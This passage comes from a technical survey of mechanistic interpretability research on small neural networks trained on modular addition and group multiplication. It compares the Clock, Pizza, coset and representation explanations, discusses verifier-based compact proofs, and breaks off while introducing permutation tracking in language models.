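Every term multiplies a function of *a* by a function of *b*. Ordinary neurons only take weighted sums and apply a threshold, so they can't multiply two inputs directly. A transformer also has *attention*, which moves information between positions in the input. Attention computes weights from the inputs and multiplies other input-dependent values by them, so it can compute these products.

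Finally, the network compares the resulting angle with the angle of each possible answer *c*. The score for an answer, before the network converts scores into probabilities, is its *logit*:

Q_Clock = cos w(a+b−c).

This is 1 for the correct answer and less for every other.

### The Pizza: averaging, then taking absolute values

The Pizza starts from the same circle but averages the two embeddings, which requires no multiplication. The midpoint is

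(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. For example, 34 + 5 and 54 + 44 both give 39. With frequency 1, their midpoints lie on opposite sides of the centre, at 119° and 299°. The midpoints nearest to such a line fill two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called Pizza.

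The next step has to treat opposite points alike and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, with an error of at most about 0.17. If the midpoint is (x, y), then |x| − |y| is approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b). Turning the axes by 45° and repeating the calculation gives the matching sine. Two ReLU neurons are enough for one absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Comparing the result with each answer gives

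Q_Pizza = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

This is the Clock formula times a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. With frequency 1 the factor is |cos(π(a−b)/59)|.

| Question | a − b | Clock logit for 39 | Pizza logit for 39 | Pizza's lead over the answer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 + 44 | 10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.0049 |
| 34 + 5 | 29 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

The Pizza algorithm does poorly on 34 + 5 because 34 and 5 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet.

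Neither method works well with a single circle. Even in the Clock, the correct answer, 39, scores only 0.006 more than 40. Networks therefore use several frequencies at once and add the logits. One Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44. If we add the Clock formula over these three, the correct answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94, because answers that are close together on one circle are further apart on another. Several circles also help the Pizza with nearly opposite pairs. For 34 and 5, the factor is 0.03 at frequency 1 but 0.44 at frequency 17.

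### How Zhong and colleagues told the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers that both solved the task. In Model A they fixed the attention weights, so attention could only add the embeddings. Model B had ordinary, learned attention. They concluded that Model A was a Pizza and Model B a Clock. (One sentence of the paper has the labels the wrong way round.)

Their first measure, *gradient symmetricity*, compares the directions in which small changes to the two embeddings would raise a logit fastest. It is the average cosine similarity between these directions over 100 random combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, where 100% means the same direction and 0% means perpendicular. The Pizza depends only on E_a + E_b, so its two directions are the same, while in the Clock they generally differ. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. The Clock formula implies a similarity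 of cos w(a−b), which averages zero over all pairs, so Model B was far from a Pizza but was not a pure Clock either.

*Distance irrelevance* measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on a − b. It takes the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same difference, averages that over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A logit that depended only on a − b would score 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85, and Zhong and colleagues found that Pizzas typically score below 0.4 and Clocks above. A high score is weaker evidence than a low one, because in a real network it shows only that whatever variation exists does not follow a − b. In an ideal Clock the correct logit never varies, so the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

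They also kept one circle of Model A's embeddings at a time and deleted everything else. The model's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at the differences a − b where the Pizza formula predicts failure. Model B's accuracy after the same operation did not depend on a − b. On Model A's isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75% is not a sign that Model A was partly a Clock.

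To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention weights part-way between constant and learned. At a width of 128, networks with mostly constant attention scored as Pizzas and those with mostly learned attention scored as Clocks, with a clear transition between them. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher share of learned attention. Zhong and colleagues suggest that widening a network makes its ordinary layers more capable but improves attention less, because each attention weight is still a single number.

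Architecture did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. After several attempts at a width of 1,024 with fully learned attention, the researchers obtained a network that scored as a Pizza on both measures. In another network with learned attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. The researchers also suggest that networks near the transition may use some circles as a Clock does and others as a Pizza does.

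### A Pizza with Clock logits

The formula that best fits a network's logits does not reliably show which algorithm the network uses. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers with constant attention, which should make them use the Pizza algorithm, and examined one closely. The Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in that model's logits, but the Clock formula explained 98%.

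The explanation involves a remedy for the Pizza's weakness. Zhong and colleagues had noticed that each circle in Model A came with a second circle of twice the frequency, which they called an accompanying pizza. Numbers that are opposite on the first circle are close together on the second. The second circle adds a term proportional to

−cos w(a−b) · cos w(a+b−c).

For 34 + 5 at frequency 1, the first factor (with its minus sign) is almost +1, so the term supports the correct answer where the Pizza algorithm is weak. For 54 + 44, that factor is −0.48. In Model A, the extra circles had little effect by the end of training, and removing them lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Yip and colleagues found the same kind of term inside individual neurons. Each neuron responded mainly to one frequency and more weakly to another, which was almost always double the first.

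We can see why the total resembles a Clock by writing the Pizza factor as a sum of waves:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos w(a−b) − smaller terms.

The accompanying term can cancel the second part of this sum, leaving a nearly constant factor. With the ideal proportion, the correct logits for the two example questions change from 0.86 and 0.03 to 0.66 and 0.45. The Clock formula would then explain about 99% of the variance in the logits of a network that only averages and applies ReLU. A good fit to the Clock formula is therefore weak evidence that a network multiplies.

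Yip and colleagues also worked out how the neurons double the angle, a step that earlier studies had checked only by running every input. Each neuron has an input phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoints it responds to. Its effect on the answers has its own phase, which is almost exactly 2φ. If the phases are spread evenly round the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral, which runs from −π to π:

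∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos w(a+b−c).

The sum over real neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5% in the network examined most closely. In 100 of the 151 networks trained from different seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons had main frequencies that differed between input and output.

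He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubled phase in simpler networks that add the two embeddings. They also showed how the random starting weights determine which circles a network uses. Frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and they proved, for a simplified version of training, that the frequency with the best combination of initial size and phase alignment dominates. Two runs may therefore use different frequencies even if they use them in the same way.

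### One approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow one strategy. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, called a coset, and only 10 belongs to both sets.

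The theorem cannot break up addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use a looser version. The neurons of each frequency give high scores to an *approximate coset*, a set of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle. If the answer is 39, the frequency-17 neurons also give high scores to 32 and 46, the frequency-3 neurons to 19 and 0, and the frequency-44 neurons to 35 and 43. Only 39 gets high scores from all three groups.

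They estimate that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. Their calculation assumes random frequencies and gives about four for p = 59. In their experiments, with moduli from 3 to 4,999, the number of frequencies followed a logarithmic curve closely. Across 100,000 seeds, fully connected networks used all frequencies about equally often, both for the prime modulus 89 and for 91 = 7 × 13. The researchers had expected frequencies that divide the modulus to be more common, as the exact theorem would require. A preference for exact cosets did appear with the modulus 66.

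The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from a replacement test. McCracken and colleagues modelled the input to each first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, as a *simple neuron*, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. They then replaced the neurons with these fitted waves. The networks still answered every question correctly over a large range of learning rates and other training settings, with ten seeds for each. This held for fully connected networks and for transformers with constant and learned attention, though transformer neurons after the first layer also needed waves in *a* + *b*. This is stronger evidence than a good statistical fit because the test changes the network and checks its output.

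The Clock and the Pizza may still differ below the level of the general strategy. They share that strategy in the same sense that four ways of sorting a list are all sorting. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connections, which programmers can write with a linked list or a queue. They accept that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute the features.

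The description is also rather loose. Under it, the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of p, but networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings use every available frequency, about p/2 of them. In their main example, with p = 23, He and colleagues found all 11. McCracken and colleagues showed that adding a layer or a trained embedding sharply reduces the number, but they do not know why.

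### Discs and tori

In December 2025 Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made a stronger claim: the Clock circuit is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. Their argument starts from the simple neuron, whose input we can write in two ways:

N(a,b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)
= 2 cos((w(a+b) + φ_L + φ_R)/2) · cos((w(a−b) + φ_L − φ_R)/2).

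Here φ_L and φ_R are the neuron's phases for the first and second input. If the two phases are equal in every neuron of a given frequency, the last factor brings all their inputs near zero at the same differences a − b, and the network has the Pizza's blind spot. If φ_L − φ_R varies from neuron to neuron, their inputs are near zero at different values of a − b, so some neurons respond where others don't.

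Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove a theorem about all the neurons of one frequency taken together. There are two cases:

- If φ_L = φ_R in every neuron, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of just two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. Plotted for all pairs of inputs, these two quantities fill a disc. This is the Pizza's midpoint, scaled by two.
- If the phases are independent, the neurons' inputs depend on four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each input.

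The proof uses only the formula for the cosine of a sum, which separates the phases from the inputs. The disc is a flattened torus, because adding the coordinates of the torus's two circles gives the coordinates of the disc.

A Clock would need products such as cos wa · cos wb before the first layer of neurons, but a weighted sum of the four quantities contains no such products. The theorem therefore excludes the Clock by assuming simple neurons, so the evidence against the Clock depends on how well that model fits.

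Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested the prediction on the original networks, Zhong's Model A and Model B. They took the neurons of one frequency in each model and looked for the directions in which the neurons' inputs varied most. In both models, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed nearly identical discs. The neurons in both models were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together on the circle, which was unexpected because dependence on *a* − *b* was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

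The torus appeared when they trained a fully connected network that received the two embeddings side by side (concatenated) instead of added. Four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed that concatenating the embeddings gave very different results from adding them, but left those networks for future work.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that the torus can support correct addition. If ReLU neurons have independent phases for the two inputs, and each neuron's output phase is the sum of its input phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. Averaging over independent phases also removes any dependence on a − b, which leaves exactly the Clock's logit formula. A network without attention can therefore produce Clock logits through a mechanism that neither the Clock nor the Pizza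 algorithm describes.

### Phases and holes across many runs

Three or four example networks can't show what training usually produces, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained a large population of them. Each had one hidden layer and one of four architectures: fully connected networks that add the embeddings, fully connected networks that concatenate them, transformers with constant attention, and transformers with learned attention. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but two appendices give 703 for each architecture, or 2,812 in all. The larger figure is more likely, since the appendices are explicit, 703 is not divisible by four, and the paper elsewhere refers to thousands of trained networks.

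For each neuron, they recorded the pair (*a*, *b*) that activated it most. If the neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the line a = b. The pairs lay exactly on the line in networks that add the embeddings, but were spread widely in networks that concatenate them. In both kinds of transformer, the pairs stayed close to the line, with a little more spread when attention was learned.

They compared these distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero when two distributions are the same. They also recomputed Zhong's two measures, using all 59³ combinations of *a*, *b* and *c* for gradient symmetricity. The table gives some of the distances.

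| What the distributions describe | Constant vs learned attention | Constant attention vs added embeddings | Constant attention vs concatenated embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input pair with the highest activation | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Distance of that pair from the line a = b | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Distance of the neuron's centre of activation from that line | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 0.77 | 1.24 |
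| Gradient symmetricity | 0.77 | 1.28 | 1.38 |

The first entry is 0.0338 in the paper's table but 0.0237 in a figure caption. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. The comparison scale depends on the data being compared, so small differences between entries mean little.

On the phase measures, the two kinds of transformer are very similar. The remaining differences are statistically significant, but the tests on the first measure drew 20,000 points from each distribution, enough to detect even a trivial difference. The paper's claim that networks with added embeddings are also "nearly the same" as the transformers is harder to accept. By one measure, constant-attention transformers are slightly further from those networks than from the torus networks. According to an appendix to the paper, the transformers are far from plain addition of the embeddings.

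The phase measures cover only the first layer. For networks with up to three layers, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). They estimated these numbers for each layer of 100 networks of each type. In the first layer, neurons with the same frequency usually formed a disc in both kinds of transformer and in networks with added embeddings, and a torus in networks with concatenated embeddings. By the logits, nearly all had become circles, as expected, since the possible answers form a circle.

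The method classified some logits as discs, and in every case the researchers checked by hand, the cause was a hole too small for it to detect. Betti numbers also don't capture distances or how the next layer uses a shape, so networks could still differ in the steps between the disc and the answer.

### What remains of the difference

In the table, the two kinds of transformer differ widely only in gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues stress that the two populations overlap and that neither of Zhong's measures always separates them. They argue that the measures mainly detect whether neurons have equal phases. That explains why networks with added and concatenated embeddings fall at opposite extremes, but the two kinds of transformer have different gradients even though their phase distributions are nearly the same.

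A possible reason is that a gradient describes how the network would respond to a slightly altered embedding, while the network only ever receives the same 59 embeddings. Two networks can therefore have matching activations on all 3,481 questions and still have different gradients. If so, the measure detects a real difference in how the two architectures are wired, but that difference has no effect on any actual question.

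Learned attention also seems to do some multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that a few first-layer neurons in these transformers combined the simple waves with a wave in a + b, and they describe attention as a weak extra non-linearity. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that both architectures have Pizza-type neurons in the first layer and Clock-type terms in later layers and in the logits. This conclusion is more moderate than the claim that the Clock never occurs, and it fits the evidence better. A pure Clock would have a gradient score of zero, so Model B's score of 33% also suggests a mixture.

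How many algorithms there are then depends on the description:

- If the algorithm is "represent the numbers as waves of several frequencies and choose the answer on which they agree", all the networks that fit the simple-neuron model share it.
- If the description includes how the first layer combines the inputs, the disc and the torus are different, and the two transformers mostly fall together on the side of the disc.
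- If it includes the frequencies, runs of the same architecture differ from one another, because the random starting weights influence which frequencies win.

Zhong and colleagues were right that networks with perfect accuracy can differ internally, but their two original models differed less clearly than it first appeared. The sharper difference, in the first layer, depends on whether the network adds the inputs or keeps them separate. The researcher makes that choice, so the difference doesn't show that two runs of the same design will learn different algorithms.

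Networks that learn the same algorithm can still differ in ways that have practical effects. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with concatenated inputs on addition modulo 31, using many rules for updating the weights. By their tests, every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, and not the Pizza. With a standard rule, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer effectively carried the computation. When they equalised the size of the learning signal each neuron received, that number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

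Networks whose computation was spread more evenly across neurons performed better when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. When later trained on subtraction, the more concentrated networks learned about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been almost unused. The number of neurons in use varied little between seeds, so in this case the training method mattered more than the seed.

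### Networks without circular embeddings

Both sides of the dispute focus on networks whose embeddings form circles, but most of Zhong and colleagues' networks failed their test for this. They measured how closely the four directions in which the embeddings varied most each followed a single wave, and counted a network as circular if the average score was at least 99.5%. Among one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34.31% passed. With two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. Some of the other networks had embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues excluded the networks that failed from their main comparison of Clocks and Pizzas and did not work out how those networks add.

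McCracken and colleagues suggest in an appendix that many of the strange shapes are a product of how we plot the embeddings, and that the network still uses ordinary waves. If we plot two directions that carry the same frequency, we see a circle, but if their frequencies differ, we see a looping curve. In their example, a network trained on addition modulo 91, pairing directions with the same frequency recovered the circles.

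This can explain the looping curves but not, by itself, the low share of circular networks. Zhong's test scores each direction separately, so however we pair directions for plotting, a network fails only if individual directions depart from a single wave. Such departures might not mean that the network adds differently, because the standard method for finding these directions can blend two frequencies of similar strength into one direction, and the 99.5% threshold is strict. The replacement test worked across many training settings, which also gives some reason to expect simple neurons in networks that fail the circularity test. But the unification papers trained their own populations with different settings, and the two original models they re-examined were both circular. Applying the replacement test to Zhong's non-circular networks would show whether they use the same waves or add in some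 other way.

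## Rival explanations of networks that multiply group elements

Modular addition is the simplest case of a more general task, in which a network receives two elements of a group and has to output their product. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. Mathematicians call this rule multiplication, even when it is something else, such as addition. One element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, each element has an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c always equals a(bc). Two teams trained the same kind of small network on the same groups and came to incompatible conclusions about how it works.

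### Permutations, representations and cosets

The ways of rearranging a fixed number of objects, called permutations, form a group. Three cards have six permutations, which make up the group S₃. Suppose *b* swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and *a* swaps the cards in places 2 and 3. The product *ab* means "do *b*, then *a*". It takes card 1 to place 3, card 2 to place 1 and card 3 to place 2. Doing *a* first would take card 1 to place 2 instead, so the order matters, unlike in modular addition. Most of the experiments below used S₅, the group of 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 ordered pairs to multiply.

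A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices mirrors multiplying the elements: ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). If we put the three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix describes. The *sign* representation assigns each permutation the number +1 if it amounts to an even number of swaps and −1 if odd. A representation is *irreducible* if it does not split into smaller ones that act separately. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, with matrices from 1×1 to 6×6. In modular addition, the irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies of the Clock and the Pizza.

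A *subgroup* is a part of a group that is itself a group, such as the permutations that leave card 3 where it is. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element of the group gives a *coset*. One coset of this subgroup contains the permutations that take card 3 to place 1, and another contains those that take it to place 2. A permutation's coset is therefore partial information about it.

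### An explanation by matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks multiply representation matrices:

1. The embeddings turn *a* and *b* into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden neurons compute the product ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which equals ρ(abc⁻¹).

If *c* is correct, *abc*⁻¹ is the identity element, so its matrix is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. With the triangle representation of S₃, the trace is 2 for the correct answer, 0 for three of the wrong answers and −1 for the other two. A network can use several representations and add their traces. In modular addition, the trace is 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is twice the Clock's logit.

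The main evidence came from one network with a single hidden layer, trained on S₅. The traces of two representations, the sign and a 4×4 one called the standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. Removing the rest did not change the loss, the error measure that training minimises. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 were used only for the standard representation, 7 were used only for the sign, and 2 were always off. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden activations that matched ρ(ab) for the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving all 120 answers equal probability.

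They then trained fully connected networks and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them followed these steps. The networks differed in which representations they used. Over 50 seeds on S₅, most networks learned two representations, usually the sign and the standard one, but some learned more. None learned the 6×6 representation. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than fully connected networks, despite having more parameters. Based on these results, they distinguished weak universality, which they accepted, from strong universality, which they rejected.

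Matrix size poorly predicted which representations networks learned, although Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to prefer small matrices. Networks learned the standard representation much more often than the sign-standard representation, even though both use 4×4 matrices. The sign-standard representation multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign.

### An explanation by cosets

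In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this set-up, training 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. They noticed that the input a neuron received from *a* took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup, and that the input from *b* did the same. To identify the subgroups, they checked every neuron against all 156 subgroups of S₅ or all 1,455 of S₆. In 126 of the 128 S₅ networks, removing the neurons that did not follow this pattern left the accuracy unchanged.

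A version with three cards shows how such neurons can multiply permutations. Give places 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2. One neuron checks whether card 1 ends up in place 3. It takes the value of the place from which *a* fills place 3, and subtracts the value of the place to which *b* moves card 1. If these are the same place, the values cancel and card 1 does end up in place 3. Otherwise the result is positive or negative, and the ReLU turns the negative results into zeros. With one neuron for each card and place, the earlier example of *ab* produces these activations:

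| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Card 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Card 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

An active neuron is evidence that its card did not go to its place. Suppose the output layer penalises each possible answer by the sum of the activations for its three placements. The correct answer (card 1 to place 3, card 2 to place 1, card 3 to place 2) then has a penalty of 0, and each of the other five has a penalty of 2 or 4.

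S₅ has 25 combinations of an object and a place. Stander and colleagues give an example neuron with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Their networks also used other subgroups, whose cosets are harder to picture. Every network had at least two neurons for the sign of a permutation.

### Why the same evidence fitted both

The number of cards that *ab* and a candidate answer *c* send to the same place equals the number of places that *abc*⁻¹ leaves alone. In S₃ this number is 3 for the correct answer, 1 for three of the wrong answers and 0 for the other two. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, the traces of the triangle representation. In S₅, subtracting 1 likewise gives the traces of the standard representation. Adding a constant to every logit does not change a network's probabilities, so a network that counted matching placements would give the same probabilities as one that multiplied matrices.

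The three-card network doesn't count matches exactly, but the trace still explains 80% of the variance in its penalties. As with the Clock formula, a good fit is only weak evidence that the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link between shared cosets and traces, and argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account equally well. They could not find the matrix product in the hidden layer, except for the sign, where the matrix product is a product of two numbers.

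Stander and colleagues also argued that representations were the wrong units for classifying circuits. Neurons for one subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, used one representation in some runs and a different one in others, although they judged the neurons' behaviour to be identical. Classifying these circuits by representation rather than by subgroup would therefore give two circuits instead of one.

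Both teams trained networks of the same design on S₅, and the features that each team emphasised were present in the same networks. The disagreement therefore did not arise from one team's seeds producing a different algorithm. Training more seeds would not have settled it, because each new network would have fitted both accounts.

Stander and colleagues warned that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly, and they tested their own by altering the networks. For example, they predicted that reversing the sign of one input's embedding would ruin the cancellation, while reversing both would preserve it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so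 the coset explanation cannot apply. Each column of the table gives mean accuracy over 128 runs.

| Change to the network | S₅ | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
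| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. The tests could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them gave little reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

### What both accounts left out

Wu and colleagues thought that each team had correctly described individual neurons without explaining how the neurons work together. The matrix account does not explain how adding two inputs and discarding negative values (the ReLU step) produces a matrix product. The coset account specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but not what values they take otherwise. If the inputs also came close to cancelling on many questions where they shouldn't, the network would make mistakes. The coset account also gives little detail about the output weights and omits the constants (biases) that the network adds to its logits, even though these biases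 are large in practice.

Their own explanation starts from a finite set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the triangle representation, these can be the three corners. For the standard representation of S₅, they are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from the set, and its values come from projecting the set onto a single direction. In the three-card network, projecting the corners onto the side that joins corners 1 and 3 gives values in the proportion 2, 0, −2. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they are built from one irreducible representation and are constant on the cosets of a subgroup. The two earlier observations were therefore compatible.

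The new account adds two conditions on the neurons as a group. There must be a neuron for every pair of vectors, and all the neurons must use the same direction. If both conditions hold, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the correct answer, so checking one question is enough to check them all. In the three-card network, the penalties are 0, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 for each of the 36 possible questions.

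### Turning an explanation into a proof

This shortcut makes the explanation testable. One way to prove that a network has a certain accuracy is to run it on every input. Gross and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less computation, an approach known as *compact proofs*. Wu and colleagues wrote a program, called a verifier, that receives the network's weights and an explanation that assigns each neuron a representation and a pair of vectors. It works as follows:

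1. Check that the sets of vectors have the required symmetry, then build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the correct answer's logit exceeds the highest wrong one. Because of the symmetry, this takes a single question.
3. For each question, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
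4. Count the questions on which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer them correctly.

The network's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of questions counted in the last step. This holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation produces an idealised network too far from the real one, which lowers the count.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every input through a network took 2.20 seconds on average, while their verifier took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the explanation. The advantage grows for larger groups because the verifier's time rises with the square of the number of elements instead of the cube. The verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee over all 100 was 50.4%, because most guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%.

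A second verifier, based on cosets, gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues say they could not obtain a useful bound from either earlier explanation, but they give figures only for the coset one.

They also inspected the networks on which their verifier did badly, and found that 45 of the 100 broke at least one of the two conditions. Some used different directions for different neurons, and others lacked some of the pairs. Among the remaining 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. Networks with inconsistent directions tended to have higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. Neither earlier account would have revealed this difference between seeds, because all 100 networks had the features that those accounts describe.

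### What a bound can settle

A high bound is strong evidence that an explanation captures enough of a particular network to account for its accuracy. The bound applies only to that network, so researchers must rerun the verifier for every seed. It also doesn't measure how confident the network is in its answers. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, but got no meaningful result.

A low bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The verifier has to assume the worst case wherever the coset account leaves something open, and a better verifier might need fewer such assumptions. The 0% result shows that this version of the account was too incomplete to support a proof. It doesn't show that the account is false, and the neurons do follow cosets.

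Two explanations could also both pass, since the verifier proves a minimum accuracy, not that the explanation is unique. The method used here limits how different they could be, because each idealised network has to be close to the real one, and therefore to the other. The explanations would have to describe nearly the same weights in different terms, such as cards and places in one and corners of a triangle in the other. A verifier without an idealised network might not impose this limit.

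If two explanations did pass, we could compare how much each proves and how quickly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these as measures of accuracy and simplicity, and notes a trade-off between them. If one explanation gave the better bound and the other the shorter proof, we could not use the method to choose between them.

The approach has not yet scaled to large models. Even for small groups, 48% of the networks for S₄ and 78% of those for A₅, the even permutations of five objects, broke the conditions. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle is that someone must write a proof by hand for each model and task. The paper shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations of several layers using one shared set of features. In a language model with 33 million parameters, this gave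 informative bounds for single layers, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

### Which representations a network learns

Wu and colleagues' account may also explain why networks learn some representations more often than others of the same size. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the sign-standard. A complete circuit has one neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the sign-standard. The 6×6 representation, which no network learned, would need 400, but the networks had only 128. Neuron count can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two 5×5 representations needs 36 neurons and the other needs 100, yet networks learned them about equally often.

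He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, derived part of this structure from the training process. They studied networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU, and simplified training by assuming that the outputs start very small. For any finite group, they proved that each neuron almost surely ends up using a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). They also proved that one pair of vectors is enough to describe each of the neuron's weight matrices, as Wu and colleagues had observed in ReLU networks. The proof covers neurons one at a time. How the neurons divide up the representations and vectors is still unknown for groups in which the order of multiplication matters, so the theorem does not establish that complete sets form.

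As with the frequencies in modular addition, the random starting weights determine which representation a neuron adopts. Neurons in these networks are more likely to adopt representations with larger matrices, because those receive more of the initial weight. Experiments on S₄ by He and colleagues confirmed this preference. ReLU networks trained on S₅ did not show it, so the activation function may affect which representations are common. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting which representations will be adopted as an open problem.

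Both original accounts still guide new work. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the representation-based account to a form of modular multiplication in which some elements have no inverse. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that transformers and recurrent networks that process whole sequences of group elements learn different kinds of cosets.

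## Language models that track permutations: same training task, different algorithms

The group-multiplication networks combine only two inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to combine up to 100 permutations in a row. Each model learned one of two algorithms, and in some cases runs that learned different algorithms differed only in the order of their training examples.

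### Following a sequence of moves

Suppose three cards start in the order A B C, and someone rearranges them in four moves.

| Move | Order afterwards | Swaps so far | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C | 1 | odd |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | B C A | 2 | even |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | C B A | 3 | odd |
| Move the first card to the end | B A C | 5 | odd |

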